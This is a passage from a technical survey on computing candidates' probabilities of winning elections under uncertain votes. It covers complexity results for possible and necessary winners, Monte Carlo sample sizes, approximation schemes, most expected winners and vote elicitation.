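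Real STV elections are often small enough for their margins to be computed. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) computed the margin, or an upper limit on it, for 110 single-winner elections, most of them in New York City and Alaska, after removing candidates who could not affect the result. The computation took about four hours with nine remaining candidates and two days with ten.

*Advances in STV Margin Computation* (Blom, Ek and colleagues, 2026) computes lower limits on the margin for STV elections with several winners. A lower limit is enough to plan a risk-limiting audit, which checks a random sample of ballots and keeps the chance of confirming a wrong result below a chosen level. If fewer ballots are wrong than the lower limit, the errors cannot have changed the winners, so there is no need to compute a probability.

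In *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules*, Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek (2026) compare worst-case and random changes in committee elections. They ask for the fewest added approvals that could change the result, and for the probability that *B* randomly added approvals change it. Under approval voting, both questions take polynomial time to answer. Under satisfaction approval voting, where each voter divides one point equally among the candidates they approve, the first still takes polynomial time but the second is #P-hard. An added approval also takes points away from every other candidate approved on that ballot, so the scores are no longer independent.

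## Can we at least tell whether a candidate has any chance?

The chance question is whether a candidate's probability of winning is greater than zero. This can be much easier to answer than computing the probability, because it depends only on which rankings are possible, not how likely they are, and a single winning scenario is enough for a "yes". Under plurality with equal weights, a fast method finds such a scenario whenever one exists, even though computing the probability is #P-hard. For most other rules, the chance question is itself NP-complete when there are many candidates.

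### The flow algorithm for plurality

Hazon and colleagues solve the problem for plurality in the explicit model. To test whether *c* can win, we first give *c* the votes of all *b* voters who might vote for *c*, since moving a vote from a rival to *c* never hurts *c*. The remaining voters must then choose among the rivals without giving any rival more than *b* votes, or more than *b* − 1 if that rival has priority over *c* in a tie. If a random draw breaks ties, the limit is *b* for every rival.

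This is a network-flow problem, in which one sends as much as possible from a source to a sink through pipes of limited capacity. The pipes are:

- one of capacity 1 from the source to each remaining voter
- one of capacity 1 from each of these voters to each candidate the voter might choose
- one from each rival to the sink, with that rival's limit as its capacity

Candidate *c* has a chance exactly when one unit can flow from every remaining voter to the sink. Since all the capacities are whole numbers, standard algorithms find a maximum flow that never splits a unit, so each voter votes for one candidate.

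As an example, take seven voters and ask whether D can win:

| Voter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible choices | A, D | C, D | A, B | A, B | B, C | B | C |

Suppose ties go to A first, then D, B and C. Voters 1 and 2 give D two votes, so the limits are one vote for A and two each for B and C. We can assign voter 3 to A and voters 4 and 5 to B. Voter 6 can only choose B, who already has two votes, so the algorithm moves voter 5 to C. Voter 7 then gives C a second vote. D ties with B and C on two votes each and wins the tie.

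D wins in only two of the 32 scenarios, but the algorithm doesn't have to count them. If B also had priority over D, the limits for A and B would be one vote each. Voters 3, 4 and 6 can vote only for A or B, so A or B would exceed its limit, and D would have no chance. Whenever the answer is "no", there is a group of voters like this that is too large for the combined limits of the candidates they can vote for, so under plurality a "no" also has a short proof.

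Betzler and Dorn use network flow to decide whether a candidate can win under plurality or veto when the rankings are partial. Under veto, the candidate wins only if each rival is ranked last often enough, and the algorithm checks whether the partial rankings allow this. A candidate can come first in a voter's ranking if the voter is not known to prefer anyone else to that candidate, so the algorithms don't need to list every completion. Deciding whether a candidate has any chance is therefore easy in these cases, although computing the exact probability is #P-hard even with one voter.

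### Why unequal weights make it hard

The flow algorithm fails with unequal weights because a flow could divide one voter's weight between two candidates. Hazon and colleagues proved that the chance question is then NP-complete for plurality. They reduce from bin packing, which asks whether items of given sizes fit into *k* bins of capacity *B*. Each bin becomes a candidate, and there is one more candidate, *z*. The voters are:

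- for each item, a voter whose weight is the item's size and who is equally likely to vote for any of the bins
- one voter of weight *B* + 1 who is certain to vote for *z*

If *z* loses all ties, *z* wins exactly when no bin gets more than *B*, so each winning scenario is a way to pack the items. With random tie-breaking, giving *z*'s voter a weight of *B* has the same effect.

For example, items of sizes 7, 6, 5, 5, 4 and 3 fit into three bins of capacity 10, as 7 + 3, 6 + 4 and 5 + 5. These pairs can be assigned to the bins in six ways, so *z* wins in six of the 3⁶ = 729 scenarios. Items of sizes 7, 7, 4, 4, 4 and 4 also total 30, so they would have to fill every bin. They cannot, because no other item is small enough to fit beside a 7, so *z* has no chance in that election.

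The problem stays hard even when the weights are small, as they are in these examples. Bin packing is strongly NP-complete, meaning it remains NP-complete even if the sizes are at most a fixed power of the number of items. Partition, which is essentially bin packing with two bins, becomes easy under this restriction.

The difference comes from the number of bins. The voter-by-voter table would have to record how full each bin is, which gives at most (*B*+1)^*k* combinations. With a capacity of 10, this is 121 for two bins but about 6.7 × 10²⁰ for 20. Small weights keep *B* small, but only a fixed number of candidates keeps the exponent from growing. For plurality, the results are:

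| Number of candidates | Equal weights | Weights at most a fixed power of *n* | Any weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete from three candidates |
| Unlimited | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |

### Possible winners under scoring rules

With partial rankings, checking whether *c* has any chance means checking whether *c* is a possible winner. Konczak and Lang, who introduced possible and necessary winners in 2005, claimed that both are easy to find under every positional scoring rule. Walsh repeated the claim in his 2007 survey and gave Borda as an example of a rule for which the problem is easy with equal weights but NP-hard with unequal ones.

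The claim about possible winners was wrong. *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders* (Xia and Conitzer, 2014) reports a subtle mistake in the original proofs and shows that the problem is NP-complete for Borda, among other rules, a result Xia and Conitzer first published in 2008. The paper also gives a correct proof of the claim about necessary winners, which was true.

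Like the Condorcet proof for uncertain turnout, their proof for Borda uses exact covers, here of *q* items by triples from a given list. The candidates are the items, *c*, *w*, *d* and some fillers. For each triple, one vote ranks its three items and then *d* in consecutive places. Candidate *w* can be directly above this group, anywhere within it, or directly below it, and the rest of the vote is certain. The certain votes set the scores so that, with *w* above the group in every open vote:

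- *w* leads *c* by 4*q*/3 points
- *c* leads each item by one point
- *d* and the fillers are far behind

For *c* to win or tie, *w* must drop at least 4*q*/3 places in total. Each time *w* drops below an item, that item gains a point, and an item that gains two points overtakes *c*. So *w* can drop below each of the *q* items at most once. In any one vote, *w* can drop below *d* only after dropping below all three items, so it can drop below *d* in at most *q*/3 votes. The total is therefore at most *q* + *q*/3 = 4*q*/3. To reach this total, *w* must drop to the bottom of the group in *q*/3 votes whose triples do not overlap, and these triples form an exact cover.

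In the earlier example with nine items in a 3 × 3 grid, *w* has to drop 12 places, which it can do in the three rows' votes or in the three columns' votes. If *w* dropped to the bottom in one row's vote and one column's vote, the item in both that row and that column would gain two points and overtake *c*.

Betzler and Dorn extended the hardness result to all pure scoring rules except plurality, veto and (2, 1, …, 1, 0). A scoring rule is pure if its list of points for *m* candidates is the list for *m* − 1 with one more value inserted. Baumeister and Rothe (2011) proved in *Taking the Final Step to a Full Dichotomy* that the problem is also NP-complete for (2, 1, …, 1, 0). So unless P = NP, plurality and veto are the only pure scoring rules for which possible winners can be found in polynomial time.

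Checking whether *c* is a necessary winner is easier, because the answer is "no" if even one rival can overtake *c*. Under a scoring rule, we can check one rival at a time, completing each vote separately in whatever way most helps that rival against *c* and ignoring the other candidates. To show that *c* is a possible winner, however, we need one completion in which *c* stays ahead of all rivals at once.

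Ranking the candidate as high as possible may not even be best. *The Complexity of the Possible Winner Problem over Partitioned Preferences* (Kenig, 2018) gives an example with four candidates and the points (3, 1, 1, 0). After four certain votes, *a* and *b* have eight points each, and the other two have four and zero. The fifth voter is known only to prefer *b* to *a*. If *a* comes second, *b* must come first and wins by 11 to 9. But if another candidate comes first, *b* second and *a* third, *a* and *b* tie for the win with nine points each.

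This complication disappears if voters sort the candidates into ranked groups, as with star ratings, without ordering those within a group, because it is then always safe to put *c* at the top of its group. For this kind of data, Kenig gives flow algorithms for *k*-approval and (2, 1, …, 1, 0), but the problem remains NP-complete for rules with at least four different point values, such as Borda.

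### From partial rankings to explicit lists

A hardness result for partial rankings doesn't automatically apply to the explicit model, because there may be too many completions to list. The Borda proof avoids this problem because each open vote leaves only four pairs unordered (*w* with each of the three items and with *d*) and has five completions. In general, a vote with *t* open pairs has at most 2^*t* completions. If *t* is a constant, we can list them all and give each one a positive probability, so the hardness result carries over.

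Xia and Conitzer kept the number of open pairs constant in most of their proofs. Hazon and colleagues conclude that, in the explicit model with equal weights, the chance question is NP-complete for *k*-approval with *k* ≥ 2, Borda, Copeland, Bucklin and Maximin. Dey and Misra (2016), in *On the Exact Amount of Missing Information that makes Finding Possible Winners*, later found the smallest number of open pairs per vote at which finding possible winners becomes NP-complete:

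| Rule | Open pairs per vote, Xia and Conitzer | Smallest number, Dey and Misra | Necessary winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k*-approval, *k* ≥ 2 | 4 | 4 | Polynomial |
| Borda | 4 | 2 | Polynomial |
| Maximin | 4 | 2 | Polynomial |
| Bucklin | 16 | 2 | Polynomial |
| Copeland | 8 | 1 | coNP-complete |

Here coNP-complete means that the opposite question, whether *c* can fail to win, is NP-complete. The figure of 1 for Copeland applies when a draw is worth half a win, which is equivalent to counting wins minus losses. If a draw is worth nothing or as much as a win, the figure is 2.

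The problem is easy under Borda with one open pair per vote because the two candidates are neighbours, so each vote leaves only a single point undecided, and a network flow can assign it to either of them. If the gaps between consecutive points vary, a vote with a larger gap between its open pair has more weight, and one open pair per vote is enough to make the problem NP-complete. This includes the points Formula 1 has used since 2010 (25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 1), assuming an unlimited number of drivers. The easy cases do not carry over to explicit lists of possible rankings, where a voter's two rankings can differ in many pairs.

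The rule (2, 1, …, 1, 0) needs a separate argument for the explicit model, because Dey and Misra show that finding possible winners stays easy until a vote has *m* − 1 open pairs. As before, we can score a first place as +1 and a last place as −1. Take three groups of *r* items and a list of triples with one item from each group. It is NP-complete to decide whether some *r* of the triples contain every item exactly once. For each triple (*x*, *y*, *z*), let one voter have two possible rankings:

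- *z* first and *y* last
- *x* first and a dummy candidate last

Switching from the first ranking to the second gives *x* and *y* one more point each and *z* one fewer. Votes known with certainty can set the scores so that, if everyone uses the first ranking, each *z* is one point ahead of *c* and each *x* and *y* is one point behind. For *c* to win or tie, every *z* must lose at least one point, and no *x* or *y* can gain more than one, so the voters who switch must correspond to *r* triples that contain every item exactly once. Deciding whether a candidate has any chance is therefore NP-complete for this rule too, even if no voter has more than two possible rankings.

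The hardness result for STV with one unknown vote does not carry over to explicit lists in this way, because the list would have to include all *m*! possible completions of that vote.

### When the only doubt is who will vote

Under uncertain turnout, the chance question is easy for *k*-approval and *k*-veto. Imber and Kimelfeld show that it is enough to check one scenario, in which the optional voters who take part are exactly those who give *c* a point. Suppose *c* wins or ties with some other turnout:

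1. Add every missing voter who gives *c* a point. Each one raises *c*'s score by one and nobody else's by more than one.
2. Remove every optional voter who gives *c* no point. This leaves *c*'s score unchanged and cannot raise anyone else's.

Candidate *c* still wins or ties after both steps. The argument doesn't work in the explicit model, where a voter who will not approve *c* must still approve *k* other candidates. It also requires that there be no limit on how many optional voters can take part. With a limit, the question becomes NP-complete for *k*-approval with *k* ≥ 4.

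For Condorcet and Maximin, Imber and Kimelfeld's proofs using exact covers already show that it is hard to tell whether a candidate has any chance of winning, because deciding whether an exact cover exists is NP-complete.

For Borda, the proof starts from the problem of making *c* win by adding at most *k* voters, which is NP-complete even if all these voters rank *c* first. To enforce the limit, the proof puts two new candidates at the top of every ballot that may be added. The second of these candidates gains a point on *c* with each added voter and overtakes *c* if more than *k* are added.

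They also proved NP-completeness for the rules that give two points to the top *f* candidates, none to the bottom *l* and one to the rest, except when *f* = *l* = 1. With *f* = 2 and *l* = 1, for example, one ballot can raise *x* and *y* and lower *z*, as in the proof with triples above. The chance question is easy under (2, 1, …, 1, 0), because a ballot only moves a point from its last candidate to its first. We can include every optional voter who ranks *c* first, exclude those who rank *c* last, and use a flow algorithm to choose among the others.

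The three kinds of uncertainty compare as follows, with equal weights and an unlimited number of candidates:

| Rule | Partial rankings | Explicit lists | Uncertain turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| *k*-approval and *k*-veto, *k* ≥ 2 | NP-complete | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| (2, 1, …, 1, 0) | NP-complete | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| Borda, Maximin | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
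| Condorcet | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The Condorcet rule is easy for partial rankings because ranking *c* as high as possible in every vote helps *c* against every rival. An optional voter's ranking is fixed, so that voter may help *c* against one rival and hurt *c* against another.

The same difficulty arises with explicit lists, because they can represent uncertain turnout. We replace each optional voter with two voters, one who always casts the original voter's ranking and one who casts either that ranking or its reverse. The two votes agree if the original voter turns out and cancel out otherwise. If we also double the votes that were already certain, every head-to-head lead is twice what it was in the original election.

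### What this means for approximation

A relative approximation must come within a fixed percentage of the true probability, so the estimate is zero exactly when the true probability is zero. Even an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of a million would therefore show whether the candidate has any chance. If deciding this is NP-complete, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a relative approximation unless P = NP.

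Randomised algorithms do not avoid this problem. Imber and Kimelfeld point out that an efficient one would put all of NP in BPP, the class of yes/no questions that a randomised algorithm can answer in polynomial time with a small probability of error. Most complexity theorists believe this is impossible. The obstacle applies to plurality with unequal weights and many candidates, to every NP-complete case in the table above, and to Copeland and Bucklin with explicit lists. It does not apply to plurality with equal weights, or to *k*-approval and *k*-veto under uncertain turnout, where the exact probability can be #P-hard to compute but we can quickly tell whether it is zero.

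## How well can the probability be approximated, or replaced by something easier?

If a rule's winner is easy to find, about 18,000 random profiles are enough to estimate a candidate's probability of winning to within one percentage point, however many voters and candidates there are. Such an estimate is of little use when the probability is tiny, because the error then needs to be small compared with the probability itself. That is often achievable for the probability of losing but not for the probability of winning.

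### Monte Carlo estimation

Hazon and colleagues estimate the probability by simulating the election many times:

1. Draw one ranking for each voter from that voter's distribution.
2. Apply the voting rule and note whether *c* wins.
3. Repeat this *t* times and divide the number of wins by *t*.

Each repetition is an ordinary vote count, so large weights and long lists of candidates cause no problems. The voters don't have to be independent, as long as we can draw whole profiles. For example, if bad weather keeps many people at home, the program can draw the weather first and then each voter's decision given the weather.

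Drawing a ranking is simple for explicit lists and uncertain turnout, and the insertion procedure described earlier works for the Mallows model. Partial rankings are harder because filling in the places at random can make some completions too likely. For example, if a voter prefers *b* to *c* and we know nothing about *a*, there are three completions. Choosing first place at random between *a* and *b* would produce *a* > *b* > *c* half the time instead of a third. Bachrach and colleagues use a method that Mark Huber published in 2006, which draws completions with exactly equal probabilities in polynomial time, even though counting them is #P-complete.

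### How many profiles to draw

Let *p* be the true probability. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the estimate from *t* independent draws is wrong by ε or more:

Pr[error ≥ ε] ≤ 2*e*^(−2*t*ε²).

To keep this chance below δ, we set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for *t*, which gives

*t* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so *t* = ln 40 / 0.0002, which rounds up to 18,445.

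Hoeffding's inequality holds for every *p* and every *t*, so it is cautious. With many draws the estimate roughly follows a normal distribution, with standard deviation √(*p*(1−*p*)/*t*). A normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so we need

*t* = *p*(1−*p*) × (1.96/ε)².

This is largest at *p* = 1/2, where it gives 9,604 draws. If *p* is 0.05, then 1,825 are enough.

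Hazon and colleagues use the normal approximation too, but they list only 6,764 draws for this case. Their formula is two-sided, while the figures in their table match the one-sided value of 1.645, which leaves a 5% chance of error in each direction. With 6,764 draws and *p* = 1/2, the estimate is within 0.01 only about 90% of the time. All their figures are too low for the stated guarantee:

| Error | Confidence | Hazon and colleagues | Two-sided normal | Hoeffding |
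|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 271 | 385 | 738 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 6,764 | 9,604 | 18,445 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 13,530 | 16,588 | 26,492 |
| 0.001 | 95% | 676,386 | 960,365 | 1,844,440 |

Under Hoeffding's bound, going from 95% to 99.99% confidence takes 2.7 times as many draws, but each further decimal place of accuracy takes 100 times as many. The same sampled profiles can be used to estimate every candidate's probability. To get ten estimates that are all within 0.01 with 95% confidence, we replace ln(2/δ) with ln(20/δ), which raises the number of draws to 29,958.

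Sampling also answers most threshold questions, such as whether *p* is greater than 1/2, unless *p* is very close to the threshold. The hardness proofs use those close cases. In the two-candidate election built from a Partition problem with 50 numbers, *a*'s probability is either exactly 1/2 or greater by as little as 2⁻⁵⁰, and distinguishing the two could take an impractical number of draws.

### When the probability is very small

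In the plurality election built from a graph, *a* wins only if the random votes form a perfect matching. With ten random voters and a graph that has one perfect matching, *a*'s probability of winning is 10⁻¹⁰. The chance of seeing a win in 18,445 draws is about two in a million, so the estimate will almost certainly be zero.

That estimate satisfies the guarantee, because zero is within 0.01 of 10⁻¹⁰. But as Bachrach and colleagues point out, an estimate of zero means only that the candidate wins in very few completions or none, whereas a positive estimate proves that the candidate is a possible winner. After *t* draws without a win, we can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 3/*t*, which is 0.00016 here.

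Hoeffding's bound limits the additive error, the distance between the estimate and *p*. A relative approximation must instead lie between (1−ε)*p* and (1+ε)*p*. Simple sampling needs about 384/*p* draws for a relative error of 10% with 95% confidence, which is 3.8 × 10¹² draws when *p* is 10⁻¹⁰. In elections of this kind, *p* can shrink exponentially as the number of voters grows, so the number of draws needed can grow exponentially.

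A fully polynomial-time randomised approximation scheme (FPRAS) avoids this growth. It achieves any relative error ε with probability at least 1 − δ, in time polynomial in the input length, 1/ε and ln(1/δ). Since *p* is at most 1, a relative error of ε is also an additive error of at most ε, but when *p* is small, an additive error of ε can be a much larger relative error.

Imber and Kimelfeld give two reasons for wanting a relative approximation. One is to compare rare events, such as wins by two outsiders whose chances are one in a thousand and one in a million. The other is to compute ratios, including conditional probabilities. Suppose the probability of a storm on election day is 0.004, and the probability of both a storm and a win for *c* is 0.003. Then *c* wins with probability 0.75 if there is a storm. With additive errors of up to 0.01, both estimates could be zero and the ratio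 meaningless. With relative errors of up to 1%, the ratio would lie between 0.735 and 0.766.

For some distributions, a formula can replace sampling. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) considers the probability that, under a Mallows model, the last of three candidates in the reference ranking becomes the Condorcet winner. This probability falls exponentially as the electorate grows. With 100 voters, Monte Carlo simulation took 46 seconds and exact computation 17 seconds. The paper's approximate formula is much faster, and its running time hardly increases with the number of voters. It slightly overestimates the probability in small electorates and converges to the exact value in large ones.

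### An FPRAS for the probability of losing

Under a scoring rule with ties counted as wins, *c* loses if at least one rival has more points. The event "*c* loses" is therefore the union of simpler events "*d* beats *c*", one for each rival *d*. Adding their probabilities gives too large a total, because a profile in which three rivals beat *c* is counted three times.

Richard Karp, Michael Luby and Neal Madras published a method for such unions in 1989, for counting the solutions of certain logical formulas. Kenig and Kimelfeld (2019), in *Approximate Inference of Outcomes in Probabilistic Elections*, used it to obtain an FPRAS for the probability of losing under positional scoring rules. Their results cover partial rankings with equally likely completions and the repeated insertion model, a family of distributions that includes the Mallows model. Imber and Kimelfeld adapted the method to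 uncertain turnout. One version of it works like this:

1. For each rival *d*, compute the probability that *d* beats *c*. Call the sum of these probabilities *S*.
2. Pick a rival at random, with chances proportional to these probabilities, and draw a profile from among those in which this rival beats *c*.
3. Count the rivals who beat *c* in that profile. If there are *k* of them, record 1/*k*.

The average record over many repetitions of steps 2 and 3, multiplied by *S*, estimates the probability that *c* loses. A profile in which *k* rivals beat *c* is *k* times as likely to come up as it would be if each losing profile counted once, and recording 1/*k* cancels this out.

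Each record is at least 1/(*m*−1), because *c* has only *m* − 1 rivals, so their average is also at least 1/(*m*−1), however small the probability of losing is. By a standard Chernoff bound, 3(*m*−1) ln(2/δ)/ε² draws are enough for a relative error of ε. Suppose a favourite among four candidates has a one in 10,000 chance of losing. To estimate this chance to within 10% with 95% confidence, simple sampling needs about 3.8 million draws, while this method needs at most 3,320.

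For example, in the earlier plurality election with uncertain turnout, A's two supporters vote with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and B's three supporters and C's one supporter each vote with probability 1/2. B beats A with probability 0.2375 and C beats A with probability 0.01, so *S* is 0.2475. Both beat A with probability 0.00875. The records are 1/2 when both rivals beat A and 1 otherwise, and they average 0.965. Multiplying this average by *S* gives 0.239, A's exact probability of losing.

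### Computing and sampling the pairwise events

Step 1 is easy under uncertain turnout because it involves only two candidates at a time. The program goes through the voters one by one and tracks the difference between *d*'s points and *c*'s. Under Borda with 100 voters and ten candidates, this difference lies between −900 and 900, so it can take only 1,801 values. Imber and Kimelfeld require the points to be at most polynomially large, which is true of all the common scoring rules.

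For step 2, drawing ordinary profiles until *d* happens to beat *c* could take too long. Imber and Kimelfeld instead decide voter by voter who takes part, adjusting each voter's probability to the condition that *d* beats *c*. The adjusted probability for voter *i*, given the decisions already made, is

*p*ᵢ × Pr[*d* beats *c* if *i* votes] / Pr[*d* beats *c*].

The table of differences gives both probabilities in this fraction. In the example, suppose step 2 picks B. If A's first supporter votes, B's chance of beating A is 0.2, so this supporter's probability of voting falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.2/0.2375 = 0.758. If step 2 picks C, A's supporters must both stay home and C's supporter must vote. B's supporters each still vote with probability 1/2.

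The same calculation works for explicit lists with equal weights, because each independent voter can change the difference by only a limited amount. With partial rankings, the probabilities in step 1 can be #P-hard to compute exactly even for one voter, so an efficient algorithm has to estimate them too.

Under the Condorcet rule, *c* fails to win if at least one rival beats or ties *c* head to head, which is again a union of pairwise events. Imber and Kimelfeld's FPRAS covers this rule too. They left Maximin open. A candidate's Maximin score comes from its worst head-to-head contest, and which contest is worst depends on all the votes together, so the difference between two candidates' scores is not a sum of separate contributions from each voter.

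### Why this does not give the probability of winning

The probabilities of winning and losing add up to 1, so subtracting an additive approximation of one from 1 gives an equally accurate approximation of the other. This isn't true of relative approximations. If *c* wins with probability 10⁻¹⁰, then *c* loses with probability 0.9999999999. An estimate of 0.995 for the probability of losing has a relative error of half a percent, but subtracting it from 1 gives a winning probability of 0.005, which is 50 million times the true value.

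To estimate the probability of winning to within a factor of two, we would need to estimate the probability of losing with a relative error ε of about 10⁻¹⁰. The number of draws grows with 1/ε², so this would take more than 10²⁰ draws. The method is therefore suited to measuring a favourite's risk of losing, but it can't measure an outsider's chance of winning.

We can't apply the method directly to winning either, because *c* has to stay ahead of all the rivals at once, which is an intersection of events rather than a union. For many rules, under the usual assumptions, no other method is efficient either, because the chance question is hard.

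### Plurality and k-approval

This obstacle does not apply to plurality with equal weights, and the #P-hardness proof for that rule does not rule out an FPRAS for the probability of winning. In the elections used in that proof, *a*'s probability of winning is the permanent of a table of non-negative numbers. Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found an FPRAS for such permanents in 2001. It can estimate *a*'s chance of 10⁻¹⁰ in the election above to within a few percent, although its running time grows with a high power of the number of voters.

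This doesn't settle the question for all plurality elections in the explicit model. In general, *c* may win with *s* votes while each rival has anything from 0 to *s*. If we turn this into a matching problem by giving each rival *s* separate seats, one for each vote, the matchings count some vote totals more often than others, because *k* voters can take *s* seats in *s*!/(*s*−*k*)! different ways. Hazon and colleagues give only the additive estimate.

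In 2021, Imber and Kimelfeld left open whether there is an FPRAS for the probability of winning under *k*-approval and *k*-veto with uncertain turnout. A short construction shows that there is none for *k* ≥ 6 under the usual assumptions. It relies on Allan Sly's 2010 proof that no FPRAS can count the independent sets (sets of points with no links between them) in graphs where each point has up to six links, unless BPP contains all of NP.

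Given such a graph, let each link be a candidate, and add *c*. One voter is certain to vote and approves *c*. For each point of the graph, an optional voter takes part with probability 1/2 and approves the links at that point. Dummy candidates who appear on only one ballot fill the remaining places. Then *c* always has one vote, and wins or ties exactly when no link has two, that is, when no two participating voters belong to linked points. So

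Pr[*c* wins or ties] = the number of independent sets / 2^(number of points).

For a triangle, *c* wins when at most one of the three optional voters takes part, so the probability is 4/8. A good relative approximation of *c*'s chance would give an equally good approximation of the number of independent sets, which Sly's theorem rules out.

The construction also works for *k*-veto. The certain voter vetoes *c* and *k* − 1 dummies. Each optional voter vetoes the links at one point and uses any remaining vetoes on some of the same dummies. Then *c* wins or ties when every link has at least one veto, which happens exactly when the voters who stay at home form an independent set.

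We therefore can't expect to approximate a small chance well under either rule when *k* is 6 or more, even though the chance question is easy. The construction doesn't settle smaller values of *k*. For *k* = 2, the elections in Imber and Kimelfeld's hardness proof for 2-approval don't prevent approximation, because they correspond to matchings of any size in a graph, and Jerrum and Sinclair found an FPRAS for counting those in 1989.

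### The most expected winner

We may not need the probability of winning if the aim is only to choose a good candidate when the votes are uncertain. Ping and Stoyanovich propose choosing the most expected winner, the candidate with the highest expected score under a positional scoring rule. They compare it with the most probable winner, the candidate most likely to win.

A candidate's expected score is the sum of the expected points from each voter, even if the votes are correlated, so it can be computed without considering combinations of votes. In this report's first example, with three voters and four candidates, the expected Borda scores are 6.38 for c2, 5.05 for c4, 3.78 for c1 and 2.78 for c3. The most expected winner is therefore c2, who is also the most probable winner, with probability 0.7.

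The two can differ. In one of Ping and Stoyanovich's examples, a single voter has three equally likely rankings:

- *b* > *a* > *c* > *d*
- *c* > *a* > *b* > *d*
- *d* > *a* > *b* > *c*

Under Borda, *a* always gets two points and has the highest expected score, but never wins. Candidates *b*, *c* and *d* have expected scores of 1.67, 1.33 and 1, and each wins with probability 1/3.

In another of their examples, the most probable winner depends on how we treat ties. Under plurality, one voter chooses *a* with probability 0.7 and *b* with probability 0.3, and the other chooses *b* or *c* with probability 1/2 each. The most expected winner is *b*, with 0.8 expected votes against 0.7 for *a*. If ties count as wins, the most probable winner is *a*, with probability 0.7 against 0.65 for *b*. If a random draw breaks ties, *b* is also the most probable winner, with probability 0.4 against 0.35 for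 *a*.

Ping and Stoyanovich justify choosing the most expected winner on the grounds that it has the smallest expected regret, where regret is the number of points by which the chosen candidate falls short of the actual winner. In the example with three rankings, the regret of choosing *a* is always one point, while the regret of choosing *b* is zero a third of the time and two points otherwise, or 1.33 on average. This is a reason to choose *a* if we have to decide before learning the votes, but it would be wrong to predict that *a* will win.

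Expected scores are easy to compute for explicit lists, and for several other kinds of data with *n* voters and *m* candidates:

| What we know about each voter | Time to find the most expected winner |
|---|---|
| Ranked groups of candidates, with no order within a group | Proportional to *nm*² |
| The order of some candidates, and nothing about the others | Proportional to *nm*² |
| A Mallows or repeated insertion model | Proportional to *nm*⁴ |
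| Any partial ranking | #P-hard to compute the scores under plurality, veto and *k*-approval |

For the second row, suppose a voter ranks *u* candidates above *x* and *v* below, and says nothing about the rest. The probability that *x* is in position *j* is then proportional to C(*j*−1, *u*) × C(*m*−*j*, *v*), the number of ways to place those candidates on the correct sides of *x*.

The last row is hard because a candidate's expected plurality score from one voter is the probability that this voter ranks the candidate first. But we can compute the expected score from each voter separately and add them up, so the time grows only in proportion to the number of voters.

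Ping and Stoyanovich tested their method on real ratings. With 5,456 people's ratings of 24 types of tourist attraction, it found the most expected winner in less than a second. The winner was museums under plurality, 2-approval and Borda. With 6,040 people's ratings of 200 films, *American Beauty* won under plurality and 2-approval, and the first *Star Wars* film won under Borda. The paper gives conflicting running times for the films, between two and six minutes in a table but about 38 to 100 minutes in the text.

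They also compared how long it takes to find the two kinds of winner in artificial plurality elections with partial rankings, up to ten voters and nine candidates. Finding the most expected winner was much faster, and the gap widened as they added voters or candidates. They say that finding the most probable winner takes time exponential in the number of voters, but the voter-by-voter table takes only polynomial time when the number of candidates is fixed. They also compared only exact methods. Monte Carlo estimation would find the most probable winner in much larger elections, unless the leading candidates' chances were almost equal.

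## How does the problem arise when deciding which voters to ask, and when to stop?

Preference elicitation means asking voters questions until one candidate is certain, or likely enough, to win. The decision to stop therefore depends on the candidates' probabilities of winning. An organiser who needs certainty stops when some candidate's probability reaches 1, and an organiser who accepts a small risk can stop earlier.

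*Vote Elicitation* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) gives three reasons to ask voters as little as possible: they may find it hard to work out their own preferences, communicating them is a burden, and people value their privacy. It distinguishes coarse elicitation, which asks a voter for a whole ballot, from fine elicitation, which can ask for less, such as a first choice or a comparison of two candidates.

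### Stopping with certainty or with a small risk

Suppose nine people vote by plurality, and each independently chooses A with probability 1/2, B with 1/4 and C with 1/4. The organiser asks them one at a time, and the first seven answers are A, B, A, C, A, A, A.

| Answers so far | Votes for A, B, C | Probability that A wins outright |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2, 1, 1 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 3, 1, 1 | 0.875 |
| 6 | 4, 1, 1 | 0.97 |
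| 7 | 5, 1, 1 | 1 |

After seven answers, the last two voters cannot change the result, so A is a necessary winner. An organiser who accepts a 5% risk can stop after six. At that point, A fails to win outright only if the other three voters all choose B or all choose C, which has probability 2/64.

The saving can be much larger in a big electorate. Suppose 1,000 people choose between two candidates, and A leads by 150 to 100 after 250 answers. A then wins with probability 0.96 even if everyone else votes by tossing a fair coin. A's win is certain only once A has 501 votes, which takes about 835 answers if A keeps getting 60% of them.

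### When is it easy to see that the winner is certain?

With coarse elicitation, some ballots are complete and the rest are unknown. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the organiser can quickly tell whether to stop under plurality, Borda, Copeland, Maximin and approval voting, even if voters have unequal weights. As in the earlier check for necessary winners under scoring rules, the organiser tests the leader *h* against one rival *d* at a time. The worst case for *h* is that every voter not yet asked ranks *d* first and *h* last.

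The test fails for STV, where a higher ranking can hurt a candidate. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether *h* can still lose under STV, even if only one ballot is missing. They start from a known NP-complete problem, which asks whether one last ballot can make *c* win an STV election with *s* other ballots. They then add a candidate *h* as follows:

- *h* goes last on every old ballot, except that one ballot with *c* first now has *h* second
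- *s* new ballots have *h* first

With the missing ballot there are 2*s* + 1 votes, and *h* starts one vote short of a majority. If *c* is eliminated, the ballot that ranks *h* second passes to *h*, who wins. If *c* reaches the last round, *c* can beat *h* by *s* + 1 votes to *s*. So *h* can lose exactly when the missing ballot could have made *c* win the original election.

With fine elicitation, the organiser has partial rankings, and Xia and Conitzer point out that the decision to stop is exactly the necessary-winner problem. The type of question matters for some rules, as this table shows for equal weights and an unlimited number of candidates:

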